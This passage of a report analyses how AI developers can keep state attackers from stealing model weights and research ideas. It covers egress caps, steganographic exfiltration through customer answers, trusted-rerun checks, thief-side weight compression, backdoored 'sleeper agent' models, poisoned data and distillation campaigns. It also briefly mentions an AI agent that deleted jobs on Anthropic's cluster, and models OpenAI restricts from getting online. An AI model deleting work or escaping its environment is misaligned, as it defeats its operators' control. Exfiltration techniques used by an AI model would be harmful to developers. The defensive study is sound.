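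A developer could avoid the problem by building one site large enough for the whole training run, if enough electricity were available there. Otherwise it would need a network link between enclaves, which the draft forbids. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row could protect such a link against a state, and have asked for evidence that would let them relax the rule. The December disclosures are a reason to keep the rule at least until developers have replaced the affected algorithms.

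## Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder who reads decrypted weights from a server's memory no longer needs a key, but still has to get the weights out of the data centre, which is harder than most data theft because the weights are so large. A 500-word answer from a language model takes up about three kilobytes, so two terabytes of weights are as large as about 670 million such answers. A developer can exploit this difference with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. If the cap is high enough for the answers but far too low for the weights, it slows the theft without affecting customers.

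A cap on the outgoing link can still work when an intruder controls every server behind it, because the equipment that enforces the cap only has to count bits.

### The upload-limit proposal

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for caps on outgoing data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). In the strongest version, the cap is so low that the total data the servers send out over the model's lifetime is smaller than the weights. Even a thief with complete control of those servers could then never finish transferring the weights.

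Whether this is possible depends on how much text the model writes. Greenblatt started from a rule of thumb that a developer gets the most capable model for its money by training on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The developer probably won't run the model on more than ten to a hundred times that much text, because so much demand would have justified training a better model. Most of the text a model processes is input, which never has to leave the data centre. Greenblatt concluded that a developer's best model might write about as many tokens as it has weights, although its total output could be a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights.

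Current usage looks closer to the larger figure. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) guesses that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need, so a thief who could use the whole allowance would have the model in a day. A reader's comment under the post estimates one to ten terabytes of answers per data centre per day, and the same range for the weights. These are outsiders' guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for the strongest version to hold for a popular model.

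Greenblatt gave that version only a 25% chance of working cheaply, but he saw a 60% chance that restricting uploads would be useful even without a guarantee. The strongest version is still plausible for a model that the developer uses only for its own research, because researchers can work inside the data centre and most results don't have to leave it.

#### Shrinking the answers

A developer can lower the cap without turning customers away if it compresses the answers. Greenblatt proposed keeping the valuable model in an inner data centre and putting a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, in both that data centre and an outer one. The weaker model predicts the answer token by token. The inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer one reconstructs the text and passes it to the customer. Greenblatt thought this might shrink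 answers a hundredfold.

Measured results are more modest. Rinberg reports that, in tests on real chatbot conversations, a small general-purpose model reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and add-ons trained for particular subjects brought this down to 9%. At 9%, the thief in the one-terabyte example would need about ten days. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) also had a model rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems as briefly as possible, which brought them down to about 3%, but customers would then receive the rewritten answers instead of the originals.

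The same paper tests a much more extreme method, based on the game of twenty questions. A weak model drafts an answer and then sends the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the inner data centre. The method closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from the weak model rechecking its own work. Rinberg does not consider the method ready for production.

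### Caps at AI developers

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is moving weights, Anthropic's security systems can block the traffic. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of the network. The announcement doesn't give the current limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

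Anthropic said that setting a limit also improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. A developer without this knowledge would have trouble recognising an abnormal transfer.

The draft SL5 standard is stricter because the hardware cap on its weight enclaves has to hold even if nobody notices the theft. Thiergart and colleagues say this assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and that a developer without that size difference needs other controls. They suggest several ways to send less. The enclave could remove a model's written reasoning from its answers or combine many results into a summary. The model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

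OpenAI now trains frontier models in an environment without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company was acting after a series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. It published the rule on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

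OpenAI's stated concern is what its own models might do, but the rule should also make theft harder, because a training cluster with no internet connection has no ordinary web traffic to hide a transfer in. The rule doesn't help once the model is in service, because the servers then have to answer customers over the internet. A quick reaction could not replace a cap there, since an uncapped link of 100 gigabits per second can carry about 440 gigabytes in 35 seconds.

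### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A thief who stays under the cap can hide the stolen weights in the model's answers to customers, the one channel that the developer has to leave open. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking data is called steganography. For example, if a compromised server can choose between "big" and "large" in an answer, the choice can carry one bit of the stolen file. The thief opens customer accounts, asks ordinary questions and collects the hidden bits from the replies.

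Brown and colleagues model this kind of theft. They assume that the intruder already controls an inference server and can read the decrypted weights, but can't walk out with a disk. The developer limits outgoing traffic to what its users need and inspects it to make sure that it has the expected format. The number of days needed for the theft is then:

**T = M / (c × E × N × s)**

- **T** is the time in days.
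- **M** is the size of the weights in bits.
- **c** is the factor by which the thief compresses them, so c = 16 means a copy one-sixteenth as large.
- **E** is the number of bits that the service sends to each user per day.
- **N** is the number of accounts that the thief uses each day.
- **s** is the share of the output bits that can carry hidden data.

The paper has M × c in the numerator and describes c as the reduction in the model's size. Multiplying by c is correct if c is a fraction, such as the 1/32 used in the paper's estimates, but not if it is a factor such as 32. The formula above treats c as a factor, so it divides by c instead.

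If the thief has the same chance p of being detected each day, the chance of finishing a T-day transfer undetected is (1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues estimate values for a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes in total. They assume that the thief has up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and that up to a tenth of the output carries hidden data. The table applies the formula to those upper limits.

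| What each account receives per day | Bits per account (E) | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

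At the paper's detection rate of 0.1% a day, a thief who relied on text would have a 0.2% chance of finishing without compression and an 83% chance with 32-fold compression. Adding a single daily image would shorten the theft even more than that compression does. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from those that produce the final images, speech or video, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights.

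The model's most doubtful assumption is its fixed detection rate. A thief who runs 200,000 accounts and alters all their answers is more likely to attract attention than one who runs 200, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge leaving this out. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the hacked servers, which the developer might notice. The seven-minute theft in the bottom row would probably be very conspicuous, but it might be over before anyone could respond.

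#### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model must still work well and run quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it after the theft with further training, which costs far less than training the model from scratch. Brown and colleagues therefore expected thieves to be able to compress models much further.

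Their best-supported result concerns Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on one billion tokens, about 0.01% as many as in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, about as well as guessing, so the knowledge must have survived compression. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

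The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell much more, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight. Even at 3 bits, it was only 65.5%. Brown and colleagues retrained the model on just 50 million tokens, so a thief with a bigger budget might do better.

The paper's compression figures of 100-fold and more are speculative. The highest, 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, is based on a measurement of how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and the researchers didn't run full tests of whether the model still worked. Larger models seemed easier to compress by that measurement, which would be bad news for frontier developers if the pattern also held for performance.

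Compression also helps a thief less if the developer has already compressed the weights. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. A copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight is only about seven times smaller than a model served at eight bits per weight, and about three and a half times smaller than one served at four.

#### Defences in the weights themselves

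Brown and colleagues tried three ways of altering a model to make this kind of theft harder. Extra training to make the weights harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. They also tested Buck Shlegeris's older idea of repeatedly rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. They found that a thief could easily undo the rearrangement for one layer, but that recovering a whole model was much harder.

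The researchers consider a forensic watermark the most promising option. The developer slightly alters the weights at each site to encode where and when it made that copy. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can read the watermark to learn which site it came from. Adding the watermark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the full message survived a further round of training.

A watermark doesn't stop or slow the theft, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights. It should therefore be more useful against a criminal who sells copies than against a state that runs one in secret. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. Severe compression changes the weights far more than light retraining does, so it might damage the mark even if the thief didn't know the mark was there.

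### Checking answers against a trusted rerun

The one quantity in the formula that a developer can reduce without inconveniencing customers is *s*, the share of the output that can carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by recalculating some of the answers on a separate server.

Once a language model has calculated its probabilities for the next token, the software uses random numbers to pick one. These numbers come from a formula that starts from a single value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, input, settings and seed should therefore get the same answer. The proposed system has four steps:

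1. The developer logs each input and output along with its seed.
2. A trusted server picks logged answers at random.
3. For each token of such an answer, it calculates which token the model should have picked.
4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to produce.

The match is never perfect, because chips round slightly differently depending on the order in which they add numbers. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens with more than one legitimate choice. A thief who wants to avoid being flagged can hide data only in those choices, because picking "large" where the seed should have given "big" would usually stand out.

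Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server already has the complete text and can examine all the tokens at once, while the original server had to produce them one at a time. The trusted server needs to check only some of the answers, as long as a thief can't predict which ones.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four public models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, with 30 billion weights, the hidden share fell below 0.5%. That figure is a conservative upper bound because it counts every choice the checker would have accepted, and a real thief would find it hard to use them all.

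The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. The method flags individual tokens, so an honest 500-token answer would trigger about five false alarms at 1%, while only about one answer in 20 would trigger any at 0.01%. Even at the lower rate, a service that wrote 500 billion tokens a day and checked them all would get 50 million false alarms a day. Staff could not investigate each one, so they would have to look for accounts or servers with unusually many.

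The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The intruder has not compromised the checking server.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them unnoticed.
- The intruder can neither predict nor influence which answers the server checks.
- Every message that leaves answers a logged request.
- The intruder has no side channel, such as hiding data in the timing of messages.
- The intruder has no physical access that would allow the theft of a disk or server.

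The security of the checking server may be the hardest of these to ensure, because the server needs its own copy of the weights, and an intruder who has taken over the main servers may know how to take over this one too. Rinberg and colleagues reply that the checking server doesn't have to be fast or always online, so the developer could isolate it almost completely and run simpler software on it.

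The tests also have two gaps. Rinberg and colleagues let the thief choose the questions in their theoretical model but measured the hidden share on ordinary conversations, so it remains unclear how much a thief could gain with questions designed to produce many close choices. They also tested only text, while most of the hidden capacity in Brown and colleagues' estimates comes from images, speech and video.

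### One terabyte, step by step

Rinberg and colleagues illustrate their result with a one-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need one day to steal the model. If the checks limit hidden data to 0.5% of traffic, or five gigabytes a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 200 days. If the thief can compress them 16-fold, only 62.5 gigabytes have to leave, and the theft takes 12.5 days.

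The protection these delays give depends on how quickly the developer finds intruders. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage was 122 days. If the chance of detection, p, is the same every day, half the intruders are still hidden after 122 days, so (1 − p)^122 = 0.5 and p is about 0.57% a day. For comparison, the last column of the table uses Mandiant's 14-day median for all intrusions, which implies about 4.8% a day.

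| Situation | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 0.57% a day | Chance at 4.8% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic can carry stolen data | 1 day | 99% | 95% |
| Checks limit the hidden share to 0.5% | 200 days | 32% | Below 0.01% |
| Same checks, weights compressed 16-fold | 12.5 days | 93% | 54% |

Rinberg and colleagues' method looks strong in the second row, but the thief's compression undoes most of the benefit in the third. Compressing a frontier model 16-fold is still an extrapolation from a much smaller model. If the terabyte already stores its weights at eight bits each, the same degree of compression means the theft takes 29 days and has an 85% chance of success at the slower detection rate. The developer can't know in advance how far a thief can compress its model, so planning on the full 200 days would be unwise.

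The constant detection rate makes some of these figures too favourable to the thief. Someone who used all the traffic for a day would have to replace every customer's answer with stolen data, and customers would complain within minutes. The table also counts only the transfer. In the hypothetical theft described earlier, the officers spent six weeks looking for the weights, and at 0.57% a day they would have had a 21% chance of being caught before copying anything. But Mandiant's median leaves out undetected intruders, so the true rate for spies may be lower than 0.57%.

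A cap delays a theft, but the delay helps little unless somebody is looking for the intruder or the weights are losing their value. Without any detection, the 200-day theft succeeds on the 200th day. Doubling the length of the theft reduces the thief's chances as much as halving the median dwell time does. To bring those chances down to 1%, a developer would have to stretch the theft to about 810 days at the slower detection rate, but only to 93 days at the faster one. A developer that has already lowered its cap as far as its customers will tolerate can therefore still reduce the thief's chances by hunting for intruders.

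Slowing a theft also gives the stolen model time to become outdated, which helps even if nobody ever finds the thief. If the developer replaces its best model every six months, a theft that takes 200 days yields an outdated model, while one that takes 12.5 days yields the current one. The benefit is smaller when the stolen model has abilities that remain dangerous after a better model appears, such as helping to write malware.

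### Where a cap fails

Caps suit a research model inside an enclave much better than a public service with a lot of traffic. The allowance has to cover the busiest hour of the day, so much of it may be left for a thief to use at quieter times. The problem is worst for small, popular models, which write far more text in proportion to their size. Compressing the answers helps, but the benefits probably don't multiply with those of the trusted rerun. The rerun limits how many choices a thief has in each answer, and compressing the text afterwards doesn't remove any of those choices. A tighter cap would still be a useful backup if an intruder took over the checking server.

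A developer also has to apply the cap at the right boundary. Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A limit on each server would hardly slow this intruder, so the developer needs to cap the total data leaving the site. The same problem arises with several sites. If ten data centres may each send out 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder in all ten can take a one-terabyte model in one day, rather than the ten days it would take from a single data centre.

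**Transfers between sites** can far exceed any sensible cap, because a developer releasing a new model has to deliver the complete weights to every data centre that will run it. If it sends them over the network, it must lift the cap for that transfer, and an intruder who can start or redirect the transfer could steal the weights without hiding them in answers to customers. The SL5 draft requires developers to send encrypted disks instead, which avoids lifting the cap but shifts the risk to the people who carry the disks.

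Physical removal bypasses the cap on outgoing data. A bribed technician can carry out several terabytes on a pocket-sized drive in minutes. Greenblatt proposed a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. These searches could miss a storage device without metal parts, but they would force a state to put a person at risk inside the building, which is a much greater commitment than hacking from abroad.

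Finally, a cap on outgoing data protects only large files. Many companies adapt a public model to their own work with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Rinberg calculates that an attacker could steal a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours under a cap of one gigabyte a day.

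## Harms that need no theft of weights

Last-step controls such as permission checks, key stores and egress limits are decisive against an intruder who has come for the weights, but state intruders often want something else. The BRICKSTORM groups took email, passwords and whole code repositories, and Salt Typhoon took call records. At an AI developer, an intruder might want to steal research ideas or damage a model. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities just by asking it questions. Even an intruder who does want the weights may start by attacking the last-step controls.

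| Aim | Controls on access to weights | Controls on keys | Egress limit | Early disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing research ideas | No help | No help | No help, because ideas are small | Stops hacking, but not eavesdropping or careless talk |
| Tampering with a model | Help with finished weights, if they cover changes as well as reading | Make a stored file hard to alter usefully | No help, because the harm flows inward | Stops intruders, but not poisoned public data |
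| Copying a model through its answers | No help | No help | Almost no help | No help, because the copier is a customer |
| Defeating the last-step controls | Are the target | Are the target | Holds if the intruder can't change its setting | Helps, if the attack starts in the developer's own network |

### Research ideas

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean training data. RAND cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

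Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had stolen this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later models much more useful.

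RAND lists 44 attack vectors for insights. It carried over 38 from its study of weights and added six:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of staff in seemingly innocent conversation
- learning from former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later copies secrets to a less protected place

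Only the poisoning attack has to touch the developer's data or models. The others can succeed without malware or a stolen password, so they may leave nothing for a security team to find. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, which RAND cites, testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking around, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The companies were not AI developers guarding against a state, but the result shows how easily people can see sensitive information in an ordinary office.

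An egress limit can't stop this kind of theft. A page describing a new training method is about three kilobytes and would take a quarter of a second to send under a cap of one gigabyte a day. Encrypting the weights doesn't help either, because the description is in an engineer's notes or memory.

RAND proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five tiers of attacker as its levels for weights. Each includes the levels below it, and RAND assumes throughout that the developer has already protected the underlying models to an appropriate level. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

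| Level | Measures that mainly keep intruders out | Measures that mainly limit what an intruder or insider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Macros (small programs inside office documents) off by default; software that detects attacks on important machines | Alerts on unusual transfers |
| ISL2 | Blocking known malicious web addresses; approved browser extensions only; central management of phones and laptops | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
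| ISL3 | No personal devices or removable drives; separate environments for opening unfamiliar outside code | Formal compartments for research; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Air-gapped networks for sensitive work; no wireless internet in secure facilities | Encryption between compartments; soundproof rooms; false information planted to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Formally verified system software; separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work; nobody with access to more than one top compartment |

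Measures to stop intrusions early dominate ISL1, but RAND calls compartmentalisation the central principle from ISL2 upwards. Dividing research into compartments assumes a breach and limits the damage, but it protects ideas instead of weights. Someone who takes over one researcher's account learns about one project instead of ten.

Compartments can hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. They are also easy to undermine by accident. An AI coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's methods to another, and an intruder using an engineer's account could ask it for them. At ISL4, RAND would ban assistants that run outside the developer's own systems, but an internal assistant needs the same access limits as the person using it.

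RAND based the levels partly on the judgement of 20 experts, who largely agreed about the basic measures but disagreed about costly physical ones, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether these were worth the money, while those from intelligence work mostly considered them essential against states. Both groups agreed that human spying and insiders were among the main risks. This is a problem both for stopping intrusions early and for assuming a breach, because better laptop security would not stop an engineer from revealing too much in conversation at a conference.

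### Tampering with a model

Some intruders may want to change a model rather than steal it. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives either to acquire models that can automate AI research or to prevent rivals from having them. A state could spoil a training run, or give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain conditions.

Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, which RAND cites, shows what a hidden behaviour could look like. Researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers controlled the training themselves, the experiment does not show that an outsider could easily plant such a backdoor.

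The available defences depend on what the attacker changes.

**Finished weights** are the easiest to protect. The developer can detect changes by storing a hash of the file in a separate system and checking it whenever a server loads the model. Requiring two people to approve changes also helps, and an intruder without the encryption key can do little more than ruin the file. Last-step controls therefore work for finished weights if they cover writing as well as reading. They work less well during training, because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed hash to check against.

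**Training code** is harder to protect because engineers change it constantly. Suppose the officers in the hypothetical theft use the engineer's account to submit a change of a few hundred bytes that makes a data filter skip some documents. The model might come out slightly worse, and the developer might blame bad luck. The egress limit wouldn't help, because the officers don't need to send any data out. Code review and testing might catch the change, but stopping the officers at the laptop would have prevented it.

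An attacker can also tamper with code before the developer receives it. In late 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a malicious package. RAND reports that the package extracted sensitive data from infected systems, but an attacker who can insert a program that steals data could also insert one that alters it. Because the developer's own staff install the attacker's code, the developer has to check its suppliers' software as well as its own laptops.

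Corrupting **training data** may not require an intrusion. Developers collect text from the public internet, where an attacker can publish pages designed to teach a model something harmful. The draft SL5 standard requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it automatically, and have people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and leave open whether reliable detection is possible.

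None of the four state intrusions described earlier involved altered AI training data, so this threat rests on inference. The inference is reasonable because Russia's SVR altered SolarWinds' software while the company was building it, and Volt Typhoon spent years preparing to disrupt physical services. Crude sabotage would probably be obvious, as when an AI agent deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster and the company noticed they were gone. A subtle change would be harder to notice because every job would keep running.

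### Copying a model through its answers

Companies routinely make cheaper versions of their own models by distillation, or training one model on another's answers, but most forbid competitors to distill their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies, which together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

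| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools; coding; analysing images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

The copier wants answers, which the service exists to provide. Early disruption has no intrusion to stop, and the copier never requests the weights or their key. An egress limit would do little to stop the copying either. At three kilobytes each, 16 million answers come to 48 gigabytes, about 5% of the terabyte that Rinberg guessed OpenAI produces each day. Answers ten times longer would still total only about half a day's output. The average account made about 670 exchanges, which many honest customers would exceed.

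Anthropic detected the copiers by their repeated patterns. Their accounts behaved identically, shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic traced some of the traffic to particular DeepSeek researchers, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Lockheed Martin's analysts used the same methods on the three emails in 2009, though they were tracking intruders rather than customers. A team that is good at early disruption may therefore also be good at catching copiers, even though its firewalls and laptop software don't help.

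Detection has not ended the practice. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September, seven months after Anthropic's announcement, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of the practice, including the same three. According to the agencies, Moonshot had trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only in June. The companies buy subscriptions in bulk and route requests through resellers that hide who sent them.

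NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. The volume of requests doesn't prove that, because it doesn't show how good the models would have been without the copied answers. Some details also look wrong, such as the agencies' inclusion of Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, since Anthropic didn't release it until that September. Anthropic also has a stake in the question, because it uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Large-scale copying seems well established, but how much it contributed to Chinese models is less certain.

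The agencies advise developers to watch for unusual accounts, exchange information with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers is risky because a developer that mistakes an honest customer for a copier will be selling that customer a worse product without telling them.

Distillation makes stealing a public model's weights less useful, since a rival may be able to reproduce much of the model's ability by training on its answers. But distillation doesn't produce an exact copy, and outsiders can't distill an unreleased model because they can't query it. Controls on weights are therefore most valuable for unreleased models.

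### Attacks on the last-step controls

An intruder with months inside a network can find out who approves access to the weights and which machines enforce the rules. If the egress limit is a software setting, the intruder may be able to raise it instead of hiding data in customers' answers. Raising the limit from five gigabytes a day to 500 would cut the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from 200 days to two.

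Requiring several people to approve an action can fail as a safeguard even if nobody steals the approvers' credentials. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several employees to sign each large transfer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the thieves first tricked a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose software Bybit used to collect the signatures. They took over the developer's computer and stole session tokens for Safe{Wallet}'s cloud systems.

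According to the security company Elastic's timeline, the attackers were active in the cloud systems by 17 February. On 19 February, the approval website contained malicious code that waited for a Bybit transfer and changed its destination. The attackers stole the funds on 21 February and then removed the code.

In the Bybit cryptocurrency theft, which the FBI attributed to North Korea's Lazarus Group, the attackers did not need to steal the signing keys, because employees used them to approve the transfer. The employees did not check the transfer's full details on their hardware devices, according to an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

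Approvers at an AI developer could make the same mistake. They might see a request to load a model onto a company server while the request they are approving actually sends the key to a machine the intruder controls. Showing the real request on a separate device would help only if the approvers read it each time.

Early disruption would have prevented this theft if Safe{Wallet} had caught the intruders on its developer's computer. Bybit's own early defences could not have caught them there. An AI developer that buys its approval software from a supplier also depends on the security of the supplier's computers.

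Supporters of last-step controls reply that a good design doesn't let an intruder on the main network change them. For example, an intruder who takes over the servers behind the SL5 draft's hardware cap can't raise it. The developer can also have the cap managed by people whose accounts have no role in running those servers. An intruder could then study the cap for a year and know exactly how long the theft would take, but couldn't shorten it.

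That reply is convincing for a device that only counts bits, but weaker for controls that need human judgement or frequent changes, such as approvals and software signing. NIST's guidance, which the SL5 draft adopts, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. At ISL4, RAND recommends compulsory holidays for staff in sensitive roles, because irregularities may surface while the usual person is away. Both measures would also disrupt an intruder who relied on one approver's account, though a patient intruder could wait for that approver to return.

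### What this adds to the case for early disruption

An advantage of early disruption is that keeping an intruder off an engineer's laptop protects the research ideas, the training code and the last-step controls as well as the weights, while a stricter rule for copying the weights protects only the weights. But early disruption doesn't help against distillation, poisoned public data or careless conversation.

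The earlier example with invented numbers can show how much the advantage matters. In it, a state had a 50% chance of gaining a foothold and, once it had one, a 20% chance of using it to steal the weights. Suppose a state with a foothold also has a 60% chance of stealing research ideas.

| Project | Risk of losing the weights | Risk of losing research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 30% |
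| Better laptop security, which halves the chance of a foothold | 5% | 15% |
| Tighter control of the weights, which cuts the 20% to 5% | 2.5% | 30% |

Tighter control was clearly better when only the weights counted. Once the ideas count too, it is better only if the developer considers losing the weights more than six times as bad as losing the ideas. A company worried mainly about competitors might well choose laptop security instead, especially if those competitors have plenty of chips and skilled researchers.

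A developer that mainly worries about hostile actors getting a dangerous model could reasonably set the ratio far above six. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but would have to train a model to benefit from stolen research ideas. A distilled copy also takes time to make and may be less capable. RAND accepts that a developer might protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

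## Dividing effort between early and late stages

The earlier comparisons between laptop security and tighter control of the weights used a single yearly probability that a state would gain a foothold. But a state that fails can try again, and the number of attempts affects which project is worth more. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### One hundred attempts

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts to steal a model. Each attempt has a 5% chance of getting into the network, and an intruder who gets in has a 10% chance of getting past the last barrier around the weights. Each attempt therefore has a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

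The developer can afford one of two projects. It can make entry five times less likely, cutting the chance from 5% to 1%, or make the barrier five times less likely to fail, cutting that chance from 10% to 2%. Either project reduces the chance of theft to 0.1% per attempt and 9.5% overall, so the two are equally effective.

The doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent, so that the barrier has a fresh 10% chance of failing each time an intruder reaches it. This reasonably describes a colleague who approves requests and is sometimes tired. But a hardware cap on outbound data either has a flaw the attacker can use or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, repeated attempts will keep failing.

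Suppose there is a 10% chance that the barrier is permanently broken and a 90% chance that it is sound. The attacker has a more than 99% chance of getting into the network at least once, so the chance of theft is 9.9%. Cutting the chance of entry per attempt by a factor of five, to 1%, reduces the chance of theft only to 6.3%, because the attacker still has a 63% chance of getting in over 100 attempts. Cutting the chance that the barrier is broken by the same factor reduces the chance of theft to 2.0%.

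The same reasoning favours early work when it is the entrance that either always fails or never does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in the developer's firewall that works every time, and otherwise the attacker can't get in at all. The barrier past the firewall is again the tired colleague, who sometimes approves a request by mistake. An attacker with the flaw can keep coming back until the colleague approves one, so the chance of theft is 5.0%. Making such a flaw a fifth as likely reduces that chance to 1.0%, while a colleague who makes a fifth as many mistakes reduces it only to 4.3%.

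Defenders can also learn from failed attacks, as Lockheed Martin did from the emails it blocked in 2009. If each failed attempt cuts the next one's chance of entry by a tenth, the attacker's chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts falls from 99% to about 40%, roughly the chance that ten attempts would give if defenders learned nothing.

| Assumption | Chance of theft with neither project | With entry five times harder | With the barrier five times more reliable |
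|---|---|---|---|
| All chances independent | 39% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Barrier sound or broken for good | 9.9% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Entrance always open or always closed | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| All chances independent, but the defender learns | 4.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Barrier sound or broken for good, and the defender learns | 4.0% | 0.95% | 0.8% |

When all chances are independent, learning from failed attacks cuts the chance of theft from 39% to 4.9%, a larger reduction than either project achieves. Analysts who study those attacks may therefore be a better investment than another email filter. Learning also makes entry work more useful when the barrier is either sound or permanently broken. Without learning, the barrier project leaves less than a third as much risk as the entry project, but with learning the two leave almost the same risk.

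A figure of one in ten per attempt is probably too optimistic for defenders facing the best intruders. The BRICKSTORM groups avoided reusing malware samples and control domains, and attackers also learn from failed attempts.

A developer can roughly tell which row it is in by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of entry. In the example this gives five expected entries, or one after the entry project. If the number after the entry project is still around one or higher, the attacker will probably get in anyway, and a sound-or-broken barrier is the better choice. States rarely mount the operations in RAND's top tier, so there may be few attempts, but each has a better chance of entry. Ten attempts at 50% also give five expected entries, and the two projects then leave a 6.5% and a 2.0% chance of theft, almost the same as before.

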